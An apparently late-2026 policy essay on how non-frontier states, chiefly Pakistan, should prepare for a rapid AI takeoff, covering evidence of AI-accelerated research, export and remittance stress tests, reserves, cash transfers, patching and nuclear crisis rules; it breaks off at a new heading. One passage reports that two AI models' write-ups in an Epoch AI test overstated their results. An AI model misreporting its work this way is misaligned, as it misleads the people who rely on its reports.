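# How non-frontier states should prepare for a rapid AI takeoff

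## What a rapid AI takeoff is and who would control it

A rapid AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities advance much faster than before, mainly because AI does a growing share of AI research. The idea is decades old, but for most of that time it was discussed only in theory and forecasts. In November 2026 an outside evaluator published measurements suggesting that one American company's rate of progress had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. The few companies that could carry out a takeoff are in the United States and China. Nearly every other government would have to deal with the effects of systems it did not build, and much of what it can usefully do has to be done before a takeoff.

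A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train one by feeding a neural network vast amounts of text, code and images and adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions. Both training and inference require compute, meaning chips, electric power and data centres. Most of the chips are accelerators, which firms such as Nvidia design for AI work. Training is a large upfront expense, while inference costs recur with every question and rise when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task for hours instead of answering once.

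Most frontier models run only on their developers' servers. A hospital in Lahore that uses one sends its requests over the internet to a data centre that somebody else owns, and the supplier can cut off its access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, though the best of these are some months behind the frontier.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the mechanism as a chain of inputs. A model's capabilities depend on its "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has sometimes called improvements in algorithms "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of two, a developer can get the same result from half the chips.

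When quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates add. If hardware and software had each supplied half of past growth, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate while hardware kept growing at its old rate. If hardware had supplied only a third, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

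Better algorithms require both researchers and chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb-Douglas production function in which labour and experimental compute matter equally and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. With the chips fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now speed up researchers about tenfold to double overall progress. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

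The square root is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If experiments counted for two thirds and labour for one third, the same acceleration would need 8 to 27 times the labour, and a shortage of chips would delay a takeoff for much longer.

A company trains a model that can do some of its researchers' work and runs many copies of it. The copies help the company find better algorithms sooner, so the next model can do more of the work. If each improvement adds research labour faster than the next one becomes harder to find, progress accelerates even without new chips, which forecasters call a software-only singularity. If the difficulty grows faster, the boost AI gives to research fades.

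Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI has taken on more of the company's coding. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents much as people at any technology firm did. Then chatbots supplied short snippets for them to copy, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. Strictly, recursive self-improvement means a system that builds its successor without people, though many people also use the phrase for AI that only helps them build it. Agents that edit files are still some way short of the strict definition. Epoch AI, a research group, tries to measure this gap by splitting a frontier company's research into six categories and over sixty tasks, scoring each task from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it.

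### What a faster pace does to a government's plans

Governments work to fixed timetables, so if AI progress doubles in speed, a two-year procurement would span what used to be four years of progress. A tax authority that specifies a system in January 2027 and receives it in January 2029 would get one that is, by the old pace, four years out of date. It might have paid heavily for something that has since become cheap, or have no defence against a kind of fraud that no machine could commit when the lawyers drafted the contract. A four-year degree would span eight years of progress at the old pace.

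AI progress could speed up by more than a steady doubling. If it ran at twice the old pace in the first year and four times in the second, the same two-year procurement would span six years of progress at the old pace. Delaying a decision adds to the problem. Even at double the old pace, an official who waits six months for better evidence would miss what used to be a year of progress.

### Evidence that the speed-up has begun

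The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, but she had no part in this project. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. The team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Across that range, the two-year procurement would span 2.6 to six years of progress at the old pace.

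The measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices produced values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may arise because the index understates Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

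METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

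Readers cannot check the central judgement because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can see the benchmark index but must otherwise trust METR. METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on companies continuing to give it access.

Anthropic's own statements support this. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is, or is expected by the company to be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra reports that in early November the company's S-1, the filing that precedes a sale of shares to the public, said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. The amended S-1 of November 10 (Anthropic, November 2026) then said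 that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones. METR had by then raised the possibility of an earlier crossing. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had passed the company's early-warning threshold.

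Within days, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026). Its forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. From METR's figures, they now infer an AI-driven speed-up to 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given this less than a 4% chance.

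Their methods give dates more than a year apart. A version of their own model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while extrapolating from what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group names the METR report as its single biggest source, so the forecasts don't independently confirm METR's findings, and they would be less reliable if the redacted evidence is weaker than METR believes.

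The group's record is also a reason for caution about dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But by November they judged AI's contribution to progress to be five months ahead of the scenario. A finance ministry can plan for a range of dates like this, but would be unwise to build a budget around any one year.

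### Reasons for doubt

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said its progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

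But Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the phrase in its looser sense, meaning that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. An interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, but anyone who cites the October report against a takeoff now has to cite the interview too.

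AI has mostly done poorly in tests of original research. "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' original authors grade the output. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Both tests are small, and they examine whether AI can work alone, whereas METR's estimate concerns people and AI together.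 A company can speed up its research considerably by having AI do the engineering while its staff choose the ideas.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a different criticism of the forecasts. Forecasters often express capability as a task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those observed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those observed at Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 100. This seriously weakens any claim that today's models can do months of research unaided, but does less damage to the claim that they are improving quickly. In the same OpenAI data, published as "Research acceleration: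 The jagged frontier" (November 2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI, like electricity and the internet, is powerful but slow to change an economy because firms and institutions have to reorganise around it. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restated the thesis, contrasted it with *AI 2027* and stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

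Narayanan has recently extended this argument to research inside AI companies. Commenting on an Anthropic chart of how much research its staff delegate to AI, he argues that delegating a task differs from automating it, and that automating tasks differs from automating a whole process. Even automating the whole process need not speed up progress, let alone cause an intelligence explosion. He points to software, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects the same in research, because people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who consult similar models will converge on similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field as a whole slows down. His argument does not depend on the weaknesses of today's agents in creativity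 and judgement, which he grants may soon disappear.

METR's finding is evidence against one step in Narayanan's argument. METR measured how fast models improved, not how many tasks staff delegated, so its result is evidence that delegation has sped up progress at one company, at least on tasks with clear answers. The finding doesn't undermine the rest of the argument, including the claim that a human bottleneck remains, or the older point about slow adoption.

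A government outside the frontier should therefore plan for capabilities to advance at one to three times the old pace, and keep some resources in reserve in case they advance even faster. It has no reason to expect its own offices, courts and firms to change at the same speed. This is difficult for a poor country because frontier capabilities can advance quickly while local adoption takes as long as it always has.

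### Who would hold the controls

A takeoff would happen inside companies, on models that the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when internal models are included. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies also use their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. A ministry that tracks AI progress through product launches would notice a takeoff late, and would be using a weaker system than the one driving it.

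The companies decide when to release a model, to whom and at what price. Their home governments can restrict those choices by law. The same companies and governments have the power to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the pause would not require the consent of governments such as Pakistan's or Indonesia's. They also expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft would extend control to another great power without changing the position of other states.

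### Middle powers, middle-income countries and Pakistan

A non-frontier state is a country in which no company or agency develops frontier models. Britain is a borderline case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent company. The category includes countries as different as Japan and Pakistan, so it is useful to divide it further. A middle power is a state with real influence, but less than the United States or China, and writers on AI usually have a rich one in mind. The World Bank's 2025–26 classification defines middle-income countries as those with a yearly national income per head between $1,136 and $13,935. Some states, such as Brazil, are both middle powers and middle-income countries.

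Much of the advice to middle powers assumes that they own something frontier states need. Japanese firms dominate the supply of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals chipmakers use to print circuits. This gives Tokyo bargaining power because photoresists are a chokepoint, an input that others cannot easily replace. Britain has the chip designer Arm and a state institute with the staff to test advanced models. Both countries can also afford to buy computing hardware. If Japan bought $1 billion of accelerators abroad, it would spend less than 0.1% of its foreign reserves. The same purchase would take about 7% of the roughly $14.5 billion that Pakistan's central bank held in mid-2025, and Pakistan needs those dollars to pay for fuel and medicine. Advice to trade on chokepoints or build a national computing reserve may be no use to a country in Pakistan's position, even if it is sound in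 principle.

Pakistan is a lower-middle-income country with 241 million people at its 2023 census. The government put income per head at about $1,800 a year in 2025. The country depends heavily on foreign finance. In September 2024 the International Monetary Fund approved a 37-month programme of about $7 billion, the latest of more than twenty since 1958, and China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have repeatedly rolled over loans and deposits to keep Pakistan solvent. The federal cabinet approved a National AI Policy in July 2025. It provides for innovation and start-up funds, computing infrastructure, rules on safe use and international partnerships. Its best-known target is to train a million people in AI by 2030. If AI progress ran at twice its old pace throughout, the five years from the policy's approval to 2030 would bring as much progress as ten years at the old pace.

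## Measuring the country's exposure and building buffers

Pakistan's finance ministry can't know when a takeoff will come, but it can work out now how one would affect the country. Six channels matter most: software and freelance exports, remittances, factory exports, tax revenue, cyberattack and the military balance with India. For each, officials need to roughly estimate the size of the exposure, how fast the damage would arrive, and which other channels would fail at the same time. The last estimate matters because a country that can absorb any single loss may still run out of dollars if two arrive together.

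### Six channels

Pakistan's software and freelance exports would probably suffer first, because a client in Texas can replace a contractor in Lahore with a model as soon as the contract ends. These exports brought in $4.6 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2026, according to central bank figures reported in *IT exports hit record $4.6b* (Farooqi, 2026). That was 21% more than a year earlier and about 46% of all services exports.

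Remittances are nine times as large, with Pakistanis abroad sending home $41.585 billion in the same year (Hanif, 2026, *C/A slips into $649m deficit*). The Gulf states supplied 54.8% of the inflow between July and October 2026 (Hanif, 2026, *Remittances nearly cover trade gap*). Many of the senders there work in construction, driving and cleaning, which a language model cannot do without a robot. Another $3.5 billion came in those four months from Britain and the United States, where more of the senders probably work in offices. Remittances also depend on the health of the host economies. The State Bank of Pakistan credits steady global activity for some of their recent growth, so a takeoff that disrupted the Gulf's oil income could reduce remittances even if no migrant lost a job to automation.

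Goods exports, which include rice and other farm produce as well as factory goods, earned $30.843 billion in 2025-26, down from $32.343 billion. Factory exports are growing too slowly to offset much of a shock. *Remittances mask export weakness* (Haq, 2026) puts the latest growth in textile exports at 1%. AI would affect a spinning mill more slowly than a call centre because somebody has to build and install the machines. Before that happens, rival factories could still take orders away by using AI for design, purchasing and quality control.

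The direct loss of tax would be tiny. Registered IT exporters have paid a final tax of only 0.25% on foreign receipts, so halving those receipts would cost the treasury less than $6 million. The treasury would lose more later, as people without work spent less and paid less sales tax. Pakistan also collects a large share of its taxes at the border, so a dollar shortage severe enough to restrict imports would reduce tax revenue too.

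Pakistan's exposure to cyberattack and its military balance with India don't fit into a table of dollar losses. In August 2021, hackers took the Pakistani tax authority's websites offline for several days, and finding and exploiting a software flaw still took skilled people then. The danger with India comes less from what its forces can do with AI than from what Pakistani commanders fear those forces can do.

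### A stress test for IT exports

Suppose that IT exports fall by 25%, or by 50%, in a year. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The base is the $4.600 billion of 2025-26, and receipts over twelve months come in 25% or 50% below it.
- Only the State Bank's own reserves count. Gilani (2026), in *Pakistan's Foreign Reserves Edge Up to $26.74 Billion*, puts these at $21.606 billion on 27 November 2026. The other $5.131 billion belongs to commercial banks.
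- Imports stay at October's level. Farooqi (2026), in *Current account swings to $39m surplus*, gives $5.869 billion for goods and $1.213 billion for services, and Xinhua's *Pakistan records current account surplus of 39 mln USD in October* (2026) gives the same total of $7.08 billion.
- Remittances, goods exports and the industry's own spending abroad do not change.
- Lenders keep renewing their loans, nobody moves savings out of the country, and the State Bank covers the whole gap from reserves instead of letting the rupee fall.

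| | Exports fall 25% | Exports fall 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over the year | $1.15 billion | $2.30 billion |
| Share of State Bank reserves | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Equivalent in imports | 5 days | 10 days |
| Share of a year's remittances | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Import cover afterwards (now 3.1 months) | 2.9 months | 2.7 months |

Pakistan could survive either loss. Even the larger one would leave reserves more than six times as high as in early February 2023, when the State Bank held only about $2.9 billion, importers could not get letters of credit, and containers piled up at Karachi's port while factories ran out of parts. But either loss would push reserves below three months of imports, the usual rule of thumb for what a central bank should hold. At October's rate, three months of imports is $21.25 billion, and Pakistan holds only about $0.36 billion more than that.

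The current account, which is what a country earns abroad minus what it pays abroad, was close to balance in 2025-26, with a deficit of $139 million. If nothing else had changed, the two falls would have widened that deficit to about $1.3 billion and $2.4 billion.

Several of the assumptions are open to challenge. The IT industry buys software and cloud services abroad, and if that spending fell in proportion to exports, the net loss would be smaller. The Pakistan Institute of Development Economics, a state research institute, puts the sector's trade surplus at nearly $3.9 billion in *Pakistan in WAICO* (2026), a paper on the new Shanghai-based AI organisation. The losses based on that surplus would be about $1 billion and $2 billion. They would be larger if based on this year's exports. Xinhua's *Pakistan's IT exports surge 17.4 pct in October* (2026) reports $1.73 billion for July to October,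 an annual rate of about $5.2 billion, and half of that is $2.6 billion.

Estimates of freelancers' earnings differ widely. Farooqi puts their share at about 25% of IT exports, or $1.15 billion. Xinhua cites the finance minister's adviser, who gives $1.76 billion. Profit's *Pakistan freelancers' earnings rise 50% to $856 million in 9MFY26* (2026) counts only computer and IT services over nine months. Part of the gap may be design, writing and other work that the State Bank records under other categories. If so, about $600 million of exposed income lies outside the $4.6 billion in IT exports, and a 50% shock would cost about $300 million more. The State Bank could settle this in a few weeks, and doing so would improve the stress test more than any model of AI progress.

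If exports fell evenly to half their old level over twelve months, the first year's loss would be $1.15 billion, and the full $2.30 billion would come in the second. Customers lost to AI are unlikely to return, and three years at half the old level would cost $6.9 billion, or about a third of current reserves. Reserves can cover such losses while a country adjusts, but not indefinitely.

A 5.5% fall in remittances would cost as much as losing half of all IT exports. If the Gulf's recent share holds for a full year, a 20% fall in remittances from the Gulf would cost about as much as losing the whole IT industry. A more serious test therefore combines the shocks. If IT exports halve while remittances and goods exports each fall by 10%, the annual loss is $9.5 billion, or 44% of reserves, and import cover drops to 1.7 months. Lower imports would automatically offset some of the loss, since textile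 mills with fewer orders import less cotton. But lenders who saw the same figures might stop renewing their loans, and *Trade gap widens 16% to $14.6b* (Rana, 2026) describes a country that still relies on rollovers and new borrowing.

Pakistan's IMF programme runs out in October 2027, the same year the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

### What AI has done to outsourced services so far

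A fall of 25% or 50% is an assumption, and the export data don't yet show anything like it. So far, AI has harmed outsourcing workers more than the countries that export their services.

India is the clearest case. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge 2026), a presentation by the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, reports that the sector's exports surged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while firms advertised fewer jobs in business process outsourcing (call-centre, accounting and similar office work). Young workers with mid-level to upper-mid-level skills lost the most.

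The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* describes the method behind this. The bank's economists used 28 million online job listings from 2020 to 2025 and scored each occupation on how far its skills overlap with what generative AI can do and on how essential people are likely to remain. They compared monthly listings for more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. Demand for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to demand for machine operators. Demand for lawyers and teachers, who are also exposed but harder to replace, kept pace with demand for the less exposed group.

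This evidence is decent but has two weaknesses. First, technology firms everywhere cut hiring in late 2022, after the pandemic boom and as interest rates rose, and comparing occupations removes only part of that effect. Second, the data don't include Pakistan. Sugawara (2026) notes in *Global Economic Prospects* that the World Bank moved Pakistan out of its South Asia region in July 2025, so the region's headline estimate, that 7% of jobs are both highly exposed and easy to replace, covers Pakistan's neighbours but not Pakistan itself.

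Pakistan's own figures follow the same pattern. *IT exports soar, AI triggers job cuts* (Hanif, 2026) reports that the industry association P@SHA found entry-level hiring at major technology firms down by around 25% in the year of record exports. One Islamabad software house said it had cut up to 80% of its delivery roles. The article also cites a fall in entry-level freelance listings from 15% of the market to under 9%, and a 32% drop in writing work, but these match the worldwide figures for the platform Upwork in The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. They describe the market in which Pakistanis compete, where listings fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, and are little evidence of how Pakistanis did in it.

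Pakistani freelancers appear to have done well. Their earnings in October 2026 were 53% higher than a year before. They may have taken work from more expensive competitors or moved into better-paid fields. But Veqarul Islam, who runs the technology firm Jaffer Business Systems, told Hanif that tax rules encourage full-time employees to rebrand themselves as freelancers. If so, some of the growth is income that was previously counted as salaries.

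Whatever the reason for the growth, these workers are badly placed for a faster shock. *Skills, Cities and Gender*, from the Mahbub ul Haq Research Centre in Lahore, examined more than 16,000 Pakistani profiles on two platforms. About three quarters were in web development, design, marketing and writing, and roughly 4% were in data science. Strong credentials and reviews also protect freelancers less than they did. They gave people a clear advantage in getting hired before ChatGPT, but that advantage had shrunk by 10.3% by early 2026, according to research by Siddiq and Zhang described in UCLA Anderson Review.

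The Philippines depends on outsourcing much more than Pakistan does. Its industry association, IBPAP, counted about $38 billion in revenue and 1.82 million workers in 2024, and expected $40 billion and 1.9 million in 2025. The industry was still growing, but more slowly than in its best years. In an IMF working paper on the Philippine labour market, Cucio and Hennig (2025) classed about 14% of jobs as exposed to AI and easy to replace, twice the share the World Bank reported for South Asia.

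One of the best-known field studies of AI at work also took place largely in Philippine call centres. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 support agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved about 15% more issues an hour on average, with novices gaining most and the best agents hardly at all. This is consistent with the fall in entry-level hiring, since an employer whose novices improve quickly needs fewer of them. But the assistant dates from 2020 and 2021 and only advised people, so the study doesn't show how many jobs would remain if AI handled the whole call.

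Some evidence suggests that AI also creates demand for outsourcing. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) found that links between South Asian suppliers and American customers grew faster where both worked in sectors more exposed to AI. Overall, the evidence does not support a 50% fall next year. It does show that export receipts are a late warning, because entry-level hiring fell first, while a government watching only the monthly export figure would have seen record highs.

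### Who would capture the gains

Forecasts for Pakistan beyond the next year or two depend on a dispute over who will collect the surplus from AI, meaning the value it creates beyond what it costs to supply. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes an optimistic case in two steps. First, AI produces little without complementary inputs such as factories, physical labour, experienced staff, suppliers and trusted brands, so the owners of these inputs would collect much of the surplus, especially if several AI companies undercut one another. Second, most of these inputs are outside the United States. If both steps hold, a significant share of the gains would go to other countries.

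History supports the first step of the argument. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the social value of their innovations. But Forethought presents the argument as a hope that depends on a country keeping its access to frontier AI, and it has rich democracies such as Britain and Japan in mind. The same essay opens with the possibility that the United States ends up producing 99% of world output.

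Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) are more pessimistic in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. Poor countries have grown by selling their abundant labour and sometimes natural resources. AI tends to reduce demand for both, which lowers their prices, so these countries' exports buy fewer imports. Winner-takes-all markets also concentrate profits in the few countries where the leading firms are based. A government can in principle tax winners within its borders to compensate losers there, but no government can tax the winning countries to compensate the losing ones.

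The two sides disagree mainly about whether a given worker complements AI or substitutes for it. If AI can do the whole job, the price of AI caps the wage. A support agent who resolves six tickets an hour can earn at most $3 an hour when a model charges 50 cents a ticket, and at most 60 cents when the model's price falls to 10 cents. Pakistan has been selling cheap labour, which delays the point at which AI undercuts its workers but offers no lasting protection.

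If AI does only part of the job, the effect on employment depends on how much demand grows as prices fall. If AI cuts the labour in a software project from 100 hours to 40, and competition cuts the price by the same 60%, the exporter needs two and a half times as many projects to keep its staff busy. With a constant elasticity of demand *e*, total hours change by a factor of 0.4^(1−*e*). When *e* is 1, hours stay the same. At 0.5 they fall by 37%, and at 1.5 they rise by 58%. In this simple model, revenue changes by the same factor. Pakistan's receipts rose while its firms hired fewer beginners, which suggests that exporters have so far kept some of the savings or moved to higher-priced work. Competitors with the same tools can quickly erode any savings the exporters have kept.

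Forethought's argument has another gap when applied to Pakistan, because owning a complement is profitable only if the complement is scarce. A mill in Faisalabad that uses AI to halve its waste competes with mills in Bangladesh and Vietnam that can do the same, so the foreign brand that buys the cloth can demand a lower price and keep most of the gain. Japan's photoresist makers don't face this kind of competition. Pakistan is most likely to keep the gains that its own people consume, such as better crop advice or faster diagnosis, because no foreign buyer can take a share of them.

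For the next few years, the low exposure of most jobs gives some protection. According to a World Bank report of August 2026, summarised in Business Today's *India's white-collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026), the most exposed sectors employ relatively few people in developing countries. Later, if robots become cheap, Korinek and Stiglitz's argument extends to the mills and the building sites of the Gulf. A prudent ministry would base its budget on their view and treat any gains from complements as a bonus.

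### Foreign reserves

Reserves are the buffer that works against every economic shock on the list. They have risen by almost half since mid-2025, but according to Gilani they were supported by multilateral loans, commercial borrowing and bond sales, including a bond in the Chinese market. Borrowed reserves help in a crisis only if the loans do not fall due during it. The State Bank should therefore repeat its stress test using only the reserves that would remain after repayments due within twelve months.

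To absorb a 50% fall in IT exports and still have enough reserves to cover three months of imports, Pakistan would need about $1.9 billion more. Borrowing that at three percentage points above what the reserves earn would cost roughly $58 million a year. Pakistan could afford this, but the same money would pay for a good deal of teaching or patching. A credit line agreed in advance usually costs less, but it is only a reliable buffer if the lender can't withdraw it when many countries want to draw. That condition deserves more attention in planning for a takeoff than for a flood or an earthquake, because a takeoff would hit many labour exporters at once.

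### Fast cash

Pakistan has already shown that it can pay half the country in weeks. It went into lockdown in late March 2020, and on 1 April the government invited families to apply for Ehsaas Emergency Cash by texting their identity number to 8171. Payments of Rs12,000 per eligible family, then about $75, started on 9 April. Officials checked applicants against the national identity database and a register of poor households, and used other state records to exclude families with, for example, a government employee, a car or a history of foreign travel. Two banks handed out the money after checking recipients' fingerprints. In total, the programme paid about Rs180 billion to almost 15 million families.

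Paying people so quickly caused problems. The household register was about ten years old, so it missed people who had since become poor. Women without a valid identity card could not apply. Fingerprint readers failed on the worn hands of labourers and the elderly. Some agents kept part of the money. Crowds gathered at the payment sites during the pandemic, and a woman died in a crush in Multan. The auditor-general later questioned about Rs25 billion of payments, around 14% of the total, including some to people who should not have qualified. An audit query doesn't prove an error, though. Paying quickly was probably still the right choice, because the alternative was months without income.

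A takeoff would hit people whom the 2020 filters rejected, such as a web developer in Karachi with a car, a passport and a large phone bill. The government would need a second list, and existing headcounts are a poor basis for one. Farooqi's article gives 2.37 million registered freelancers, but even the highest estimate of freelance exports works out at only about $740 each a year. For call centres, Geo News' *AI is coming for Pakistan's freelancers. We need to talk about it* reports exports of $328 million and more than a million workers, or about $330 a head. Many of the people counted must work part-time, serve domestic clients or not work at all.

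Bank records would be a better trigger. The State Bank could identify people whose foreign receipts had been regular for a year, ask for their consent in advance, and pay them when three months' receipts fell below half their earlier average. Supporting 300,000 of them with Rs40,000 a month, roughly a minimum wage, for six months would cost Rs72 billion ($260 million at November's exchange rate). The old programme would still be the right tool if remittances or factory jobs failed. Prices have roughly doubled since 2020, so a payment of the same real value to 15 million families would now cost about Rs360 billion, or $1.3 billion. The treasury would pay this in rupees, but families would spend some of it on imported fuel and cooking oil, so without reserves to cover those imports the payments would weaken the currency.

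### Emergency patching

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models ("PHP rushes out emergency patches...", The Next Web, October 2026). Word of the flaws got out early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites ("PHP2Shell postmortem", TechTarget, December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there was no known wider damage ("PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive", SC Media UK, October 2026).

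Every ministry in Islamabad can assess how it responded during those five days. It can record how many hours it took to compile a complete list of its servers running PHP, when it had patched half of them, and when it had patched the last. It can also record who had the authority to take a public service offline overnight and whether that person used it.

Ten engineers who each need an hour to update a server can update 80 in an eight-hour day, or 400 in five days. A department with 2,000 servers would need 25 days. Hiring five times as many engineers is unrealistic, so the department has to automate updates, retire old machines and decide beforehand which 400 servers to update first. Those that run payment systems, the identity database and the power grid should come first. Machines running software too old to receive a fix should come off the internet immediately.

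AI will find more flaws in software that Pakistan uses but doesn't maintain, and the time between the release of a fix and attacks that exploit the flaw is more likely to shrink than grow. Pakistan's National CERT, the state's computer emergency team, already issues warnings. It would be more useful if it could also order systems disconnected and had a small fund for the provinces, whose hospitals and land registries rarely have their own security staff. Two unannounced drills a year would cost little.

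### Nuclear decisions and crisis hotlines

India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and a missile needs only minutes to cross between them. AI could unsettle this balance even if it never controls a weapon. If Pakistani commanders believed that Indian systems could find their mobile launchers from satellite images, they might disperse the launchers early in a crisis or let officers in the field decide whether to use them. Either step would protect the weapons from a first strike but make an accident more likely. India's membership in Pax Silica, the US-led grouping for secure AI supply chains, could strengthen this belief even if Indian forces had gained nothing from it.

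Pakistan can unilaterally adopt a rule that only people decide on nuclear use and that no AI output is sufficient warning of an attack. The National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, could put this in writing, along with a requirement that two independent sources that do not share software confirm any alarm. American and Chinese leaders affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear use in November 2024, so neither Pakistan nor India would look weak by repeating it. Although neither could verify the other's promise, the rule would still be worth having because it protects Pakistan from its own errors.

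The hotlines have a mixed record. The two armies' directors-general of military operations have had a direct line since 1971, and they used it on 10 May 2025 to end four days of missile and drone strikes. In March 2022, however, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan says nobody in India called to warn it, although the line was open, and India acknowledged the accident two days later. Neither side had a firm rule about when to use the line.

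A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. It doesn't cover cruise missiles, the type India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. Extending the agreement to include them would be a modest start. The two armies could also agree to call each other within an hour of any unexplained launch, drone incursion or military network failure, and to say plainly if they don't yet know the cause. Admitting this uncertainty matters more as AI makes attacks cheaper and harder to trace, because a criminal group or malfunctioning program might cause an incident that initially looks like the start of a war.

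## Deciding what to build, what to adopt and what to wait for

Reserves and emergency payments give a government more time, but it also has to decide what to spend on AI itself. It can train a national model from scratch. It can adapt someone else's model, either by connecting it to local records or by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples such as Urdu medical notes. Or it can wait, since the same capability will probably cost far less next year. It can choose differently for each task. A ministry could sensibly adapt a model for crop advice this winter, put off a court-records project until 2028 and never train a model of its own.

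### The advantages of coming late

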